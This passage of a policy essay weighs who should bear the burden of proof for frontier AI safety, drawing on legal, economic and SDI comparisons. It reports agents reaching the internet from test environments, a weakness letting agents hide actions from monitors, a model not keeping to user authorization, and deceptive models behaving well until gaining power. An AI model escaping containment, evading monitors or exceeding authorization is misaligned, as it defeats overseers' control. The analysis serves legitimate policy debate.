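The pause was useful because it gave engineers time to find faults that the company would otherwise have left in place while training continued. The results also show how unreliable the old defenses were. OpenAI cautiously claimed that its tests of the new defenses had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used them.

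Such a test is also limited in what it can prove. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries, but further training is meant to produce stronger ones. If today's agents find no exit, a more capable agent may still find one next month. OpenAI would need to repeat the search as its models improved, and it could not be sure that each search came early enough.

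OpenAI's post also describes "offline environments", which give models simulated services instead of a live internet connection. Removing connections provides better evidence of containment than a failed escape attempt alone, because the argument then doesn't depend only on how capable the model is. Engineers still have to check that every connection is gone, since the agents were able to move between systems that were supposed to be separate.

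### The model that OpenAI shelved

While training was paused, OpenAI also canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorized it to do.

This case differs from the decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because the tests had found a fault. Even a rule that restricted only models known to be dangerous could have led to the same result. The case is still evidence about company judgment, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own tests went badly, though no law required it to. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

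Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, although it had dropped its general pledge to pause. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can therefore pause without a binding promise, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again.

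### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He also called for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

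Embedded evaluators could see much more than a tester who receives a finished model a few days before release. They could examine training methods, read records of what agents had done and check whether the company's monitoring worked. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had said it would need this kind of deep access to rule out hidden misbehavior in future models.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had such access in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and published their findings on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That weakness is serious because OpenAI relies on monitoring as one of its main safeguards.

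OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Unlike the regulator at Darlington, they had no power to make OpenAI wait until they were satisfied. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks before they published their findings.

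## Who should bear the burden when testing cannot settle the question

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026 before outside reviewers had verified its repairs. People can agree about how little the tests show and still disagree about whether a company should go ahead, because they disagree about which side should lose when the evidence is unclear.

### The case for putting it on the developer

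In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that the developers of frontier models should bear the burden of proof, and refused to treat powerful models as "safe unless proven unsafe". They pointed out that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A rule that lets companies release any model not proved dangerous would therefore let them release every model whose dangers the tests missed.

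One of their reasons was that developers know their own systems well, while governments may be slow to build the necessary expertise. In an economic analysis of courts, Hay and Spier (1997) similarly argued that a well-placed burden of proof can reduce what the two sides spend on gathering evidence. A company can hand over its training records much more cheaply than an outsider could reconstruct them. SDI's critics also depended on information that the program's supporters held.

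Developers have the best records, which is a good reason to make them disclose what they know. But in the hardest cases, the developer does not know whether its model is safe either. Having the best records does not explain why the decision should go against the developer when those records are inconclusive.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs gives a reason that covers those cases. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), he argues that shifting the burden of proof gives firms an incentive to research the risks of their own products. Affirmative safety would create the same incentive.

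Developers also gain from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Kolt (2024) calls this a market failure and attributes it to the pressure on AI companies to outpace their competitors and the likelihood that they won't pay the full social cost of the damage their systems do. This argument holds even if the company and its critics know equally little, because people tend to accept more risk when somebody else will suffer the loss. It fits SDI less well because, although contractors and laboratories profited from the program, the president who decided to rely on the shield would also have been in danger if it failed.

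The last argument concerns irreversible mistakes. If a regulator wrongly holds back a safe model, the developer can still release it a year later, but withdrawing a model that helped cause an epidemic won't undo the epidemic. Bengio and colleagues were especially worried that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. This argument is strong for a small class of models and has little bearing on the rest. But delay can cause permanent losses too, since a patient may die during the year when the model might have helped find a treatment.

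### The case against

Nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, even one as simple as a kitchen knife. Yet a bill in Hawaii would have required people who want to introduce an AI innovation to show that it "does not cause harm", according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. Wasil and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues ask only for evidence that the risk is below an acceptable limit, so this objection does not defeat their proposals. But if nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence, their requirement is also impossible to meet in practice.

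The Hawaii bill cited the precautionary principle, which has a milder and a stronger form. The milder form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, held that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage, but it did not assign the burden of proof. In 1998 a meeting of environmentalists issued the stronger form, the Wingspread Declaration, which put that burden on whoever proposed an activity.

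In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein quotes both texts and rejects the stronger form because it "leads in no direction at all". He argues that every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market leaves patients with the disease. He thinks people overlook such risks partly because they mind losses more than they value equal gains, and partly because unfamiliar dangers worry them more than familiar ones that are statistically larger.

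SDI illustrates his point. Reagan wanted a shield because he thought relying on the threat of retaliation was dangerous. A rule against every step that might lead to nuclear war would have forbidden the country both to rely on the shield and to keep relying on its missiles.

A regulator can instead apply the burden of proof to a single decision and let the developer argue that waiting would be more dangerous. Sunstein accepted that even a small chance of disaster can justify regulation. His argument gives regulators a good reason to count the risks of delay, but they could still require the developer to show that those risks are larger than the risks of going ahead.

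Adam Thierer objects to the burden itself. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that requiring innovators to get approval from officials first will leave the public with fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. He calls this requirement the "mother, may I" approach in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) allows for many policies between a red light and a green light, but treats the choice of starting point as crucial.

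A demand for proof also favors technology already in use, because it has a track record. A new technology may be rejected even if it is safer. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe such a case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping, a benefit officials had seen less clearly than the danger.

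But encryption could not have killed a million people in a week. If the government's fears had proved right, it could have changed course after some harm. A country can also recover from a few years of slower growth. Thierer's argument is therefore convincing for most AI products, but much less so for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. New systems would not always be rejected, either, because they can sometimes build up a record under supervision, as drugs do in trials. SDI could not, so by Parnas's argument its supporters would have failed to meet the burden of proof however long they worked.

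A developer that waits may also fall behind less careful rivals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that, without research breakthroughs, developers must either accept this or risk building unsafe systems. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so withholding a model cannot keep its abilities from the public for long. Meanwhile, hospitals and software companies may lack a tool that could find flaws in their systems before attackers do.

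As with Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause, the objection is much weaker against a rule that covers all the leading developers. A delay of a few months can also help if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly sympathetic to voluntary evaluations before release.

### When a release is worth the risk

Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is not, and let p be the probability that it is safe. Keeping it out of use leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Releasing it is then worthwhile on average if

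pB − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(B + L)

If the possible loss equals the benefit, a probability of safety just over 50 percent is enough. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the probability must exceed 99.9 percent. A developer might honestly believe that its model is very probably safe and still fall far short of that threshold.

The bar is lower if waiting does harm of its own. Suppose that an attack will cause damage C unless defenders have the new model. Keeping the model back now has a value of −C instead of zero, and the condition becomes p > (L − C)/(B + L). With L at 999 times B, the results are:

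| Harm from waiting | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 100 times B | 89.9% |
| 500 times B | 49.9% |
| 999 times B | 0 |

In the last row, waiting is as bad as the worst result of release, so there is no reason to wait. Someone who believes a careless rival is about to cause the same catastrophe anyway is in nearly that position. People who accept the same formula can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the rival. Supporters of a release also have to show that it would prevent the harm, since releasing a second dangerous model may do nothing to stop the first.

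Waiting has the opposite effect if it answers the question. Suppose another year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe. Releasing it now would then gain only the benefit of having it a year sooner. If that benefit is a tenth of B and waiting does no other harm, skipping the tests is justified only if the model is more than 99.99 percent likely to be safe. But a year of tests that cannot answer the question is worth much less. After another year of simulations, SDI's engineers still would not have known which decoys the Soviet Union had kept secret.

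### When nobody agrees on the probability

The formula assumes that someone can supply p. Suppose a model must be at least 99.9 percent likely to be safe before release, and one expert puts the probability at 99.95 percent while another puts it at 90 percent. The model then passes a test that every safe model passes, but that a dangerous model would also pass 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the first expert's estimate should rise to 99.96 percent and the second's to 91.8 percent, so they still disagree about whether to release it.

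To persuade the doubtful expert, they would need evidence that a dangerous model would produce less than about once in 111 tries. Passing 22 tests like the first would be enough if the results were independent. But a model that recognizes one test may well recognize the other 21, in which case the extra passes would add almost no evidence.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and rejects such calculations for AI catastrophes. People can base a probability on many similar past events, as car insurers do, or on an exact model, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is available for AI risk, so estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. They think the costs and benefits of a policy are just as uncertain, since a policy meant to reduce a danger might increase it.

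They also call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't support ignoring the risk, because astronomers were right to keep watching the asteroid while they were unsure.

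For frontier AI, people may not even be able to list the outcomes that need probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) therefore recommends systematically inventing detailed catastrophes and then estimating the loss and probability of each. This could reveal a danger the developer had missed, but any total would still leave out the dangers nobody imagined.

An article in Lawfare recommends another approach for AI, a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad, without estimating probabilities. If the worst result of releasing a model is an epidemic and the worst result of waiting is a year without a useful product, the strategy clearly favors waiting. It is less helpful if waiting could also end in catastrophe, for example because a rival releases a worse model. It would also have been less helpful in choosing between SDI and retaliation, since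 the worst result of relying on either was nuclear war.

If p is unusable, the formula can justify neither a release nor a ban, so the decision depends on the default. Narayanan and Kapoor want that default to favor freedom. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they regard forecasts of AI catastrophe as such beliefs.

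That principle has weight, especially when the restriction is broad and permanent. But a company's confidence that its model won't cause a catastrophe is also a controversial belief. If the company acts on it, people who reject that belief bear the risk whether or not they use the model. The principle does not justify putting the company's freedom ahead of theirs.

### The standard and the incentives it creates

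In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, examines how strong evidence should have to be. He compares the usual rule in American civil courts, that a claim must be more likely true than not, with the way doctors choose treatments. A sensible doctor would not use a 50 percent chance of illness as the threshold for every treatment. The doctor might give a cheap vitamin to someone who probably doesn't need it, but would want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting a dangerous cancer treatment.

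Kaplow applies the same reasoning to licenses, which permit or forbid future conduct. He notes that an examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before letting him carry hazardous cargo than before giving him an ordinary license. The release formula is a simple version of this reasoning. Kaplow also considers how common harmful applicants are. If 70 of every 100 applicants would do harm, an examiner should be more suspicious of a borderline result than if only one would. He warns that ignoring these base rates would lead to worse decisions. For catastrophic AI, however, there is no population of past applicants from which to estimate a base rate.

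In Kaplow's basic model, the judge can weigh the probabilities and needs a default only to break an exact tie. The default matters far more when experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

The standard of proof also changes what people do before they apply for approval. Kaplow calls situations like this "mixed cases" and gives the example of drug companies, which decide what research to fund partly by considering what regulators will approve. A stricter standard discourages harmful projects, but it also discourages harmless ones whose developers fear a mistaken refusal. A regulator has to weigh both effects along with the risk of approving a bad product.

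The choice of standard can even determine whether the evidence exists. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on a serious safety study before a release worth $1 billion to it. The chances of approval below are invented:

| Standard | Without the study | With the study | Expected gain from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 95% | 98% | $30 million |
| Demanding | 10% | 60% | $500 million |
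| Nearly impossible | 0 | 2% | $20 million |

Only the demanding standard makes the study worth its cost. Under a lax standard, the developer expects approval without the study, and under a nearly impossible one, it expects refusal however much it spends. Sachs's argument that putting the burden on a firm encourages research therefore holds only if good research has a reasonable chance of changing the decision.

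SDI's organizers could get research money without first showing that the software was trustworthy, and the program spent little on the hardest software questions. A rule that released money in stages, as engineers answered those questions, would have given the organizers a stronger reason to address them. But if Parnas was right, no amount of work could have met the standard for replacing deterrence, and the rule would have saved money instead of producing evidence.

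Kaplow observes that if applications are expensive, only people who expect a large enough benefit will apply. That supports the worry that licensing would favor large companies such as OpenAI.

Kaplow also argues that governments should face an especially high standard of proof when they might use prosecutions against political opponents. A burden on developers removes some of that protection, because an official who dislikes a company can refuse its application by claiming to be unconvinced. Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar concern about licensing, and cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, though they would also slow decisions.

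### A burden that grows with the stakes

Many of these objections are weaker if only the most dangerous systems face a heavy burden. Bengio and colleagues proposed requirements that would take effect automatically when AI systems reached certain abilities, and relax if progress turned out to be slow. Small, predictable models would face little paperwork. People who disagree about the future of AI could accept such requirements more easily, because a developer can show with less effort that a limited model is safe.

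The burden of proof should become heavier when the possible loss grows faster than the benefit. As Kaplow notes, multiplying both by the same amount does not change the balance. If a new model could do 1,000 times as much harm as an old one but also 1,000 times as much good, the formula requires the same probability of safety for both.

A graduated burden would have suited SDI fairly well, requiring weaker evidence for a shield that only supplemented retaliation. The main danger would have been that, after a few quiet years, leaders might come to rely on the shield alone. They would then have been using it for a purpose nobody had shown it could serve.

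Regulators must know what a frontier model can do before they can tell which standard applies. If tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer is mistakenly held to the easier standard. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted large safety margins, so that the stricter rules would apply before tests clearly showed the danger. Some harmless models would also fall under those rules, but the added burden is modest if the first steps are better security and closer monitoring.

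Governments can also reduce the possible loss. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to licensing. They want governments to screen orders for biological materials, help software companies find and fix their flaws, and build early warning systems. Under the formula, reducing the possible loss from 999 times the benefit to 99 times would lower the required probability of safety from 99.9 to 99 percent. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

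They admit in their later essay that governments have been slow to make such investments, partly because so many agencies would have to cooperate. Until governments make them, a model's developer cannot count on defenses that might exist in a few years. During SDI, the closest equivalent to resilience was keeping the retaliatory missiles, which the country could have relied on if the shield failed.

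### Limited release and systems that people can check

Releasing a system in stages can make up for some of the missing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen without a special rule, since organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

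This argument is persuasive about a foolish robot, but less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and say developers can catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They may be right, but the developer then has to show that these methods work. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so caution by those who deploy a model later could not have prevented it.

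The military could have put a few SDI interceptors in orbit and learned about launches, communications and broken parts, but it would not have learned how the software would handle real Soviet decoys.

Regulators could also require designs that outsiders can check. The Eastport group hoped that a loosely coordinated missile defense would be easier to test, and Canada's regulator made Ontario Hydro redesign its reactor software after temporarily approving it. This requirement applies early, when the developer can still change the design easily. It also gives researchers a goal, and it gives a company that wants to sell its next model a reason to pay for work on understanding that model.

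A clearer design would have removed some ordinary errors from SDI's software, but it would not have shown what the enemy would do. The obstacle for frontier models is that nobody knows how to make their parameters readable. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, including research on this problem. Until that research succeeds, regulators could apply the duty to the system around the model, for example by requiring offline training environments like OpenAI's.

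### Liability after the harm

Liability fits what an article in Communications of the ACM calls permissionless innovation, which leaves innovation mostly free and intervenes only after the fact. It leaves predicting the probability of harm to the developer, which probably knows more than a regulator and has to pay for its mistakes.

However, liability gives a company too little reason for caution, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to both the company and society, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The release is worth the risk to society only if the model is at least 99.9 percent likely to be safe. If the company has only $490 billion to lose, its owners can expect to profit as long as that likelihood is above 98 percent. They would accept up to a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, about 20 times as much as society should.

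In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person also has to prove what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this difficulty and add that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. If a criminal used several AI models and a search engine to plan an attack, it might be impossible to tell which one made the difference. Requiring developers to keep records of dangerous requests would help, but it would give users somewhat less privacy.

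Bengio and colleagues wanted liability in addition to safety cases. A developer would have to pay if its safety claims turned out to be false, which would give it a reason not to exaggerate. It would also be responsible for foreseeable harm from releasing a powerful system whose behavior it could not predict, so it could not defend itself by saying that nobody understood the model.

This works reasonably well for a mistaken tax form or a stolen password. It would not have worked for SDI, because a nuclear war might have left no court to hear the case and no contractor to pay damages.

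### A burden on whoever wants a change

Some people would put the burden on anyone who wants to change existing arrangements. An article in Lawfare about AI companions argues that legislators are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, since a mistaken early law can outlast the technology it was meant to control. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise want stronger justification for a restriction that acts on predicted harms, limits people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal political process. They add that supporters of such measures should say where they would stop.

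These are sensible demands on legislators, but the rule can place the burden on opposite sides at different times. The 2002 deployment order moved it from the supporters of missile defense to its critics, although the tests were still inconclusive. A government that expects to lose the argument can therefore gain an advantage by acting first.

With frontier AI, people also disagree about what counts as a change. A licensing law would change the legal rules, so Thierer can say that its supporters must prove their case. Bengio and his coauthors can put the burden on the company that built the model, because a model with new abilities changes the risks people face. Existing law favors the company in most places, but this reflects when legislators wrote it and is not evidence about the model.

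The two sides disagree less about producing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops. Bengio and colleagues want the same kinds of disclosure and much deeper access for outside auditors. A government could require much of this without settling who is right about catastrophe. It would still have to decide what happens when a company has disclosed everything it knows and nobody can tell whether its model is safe.
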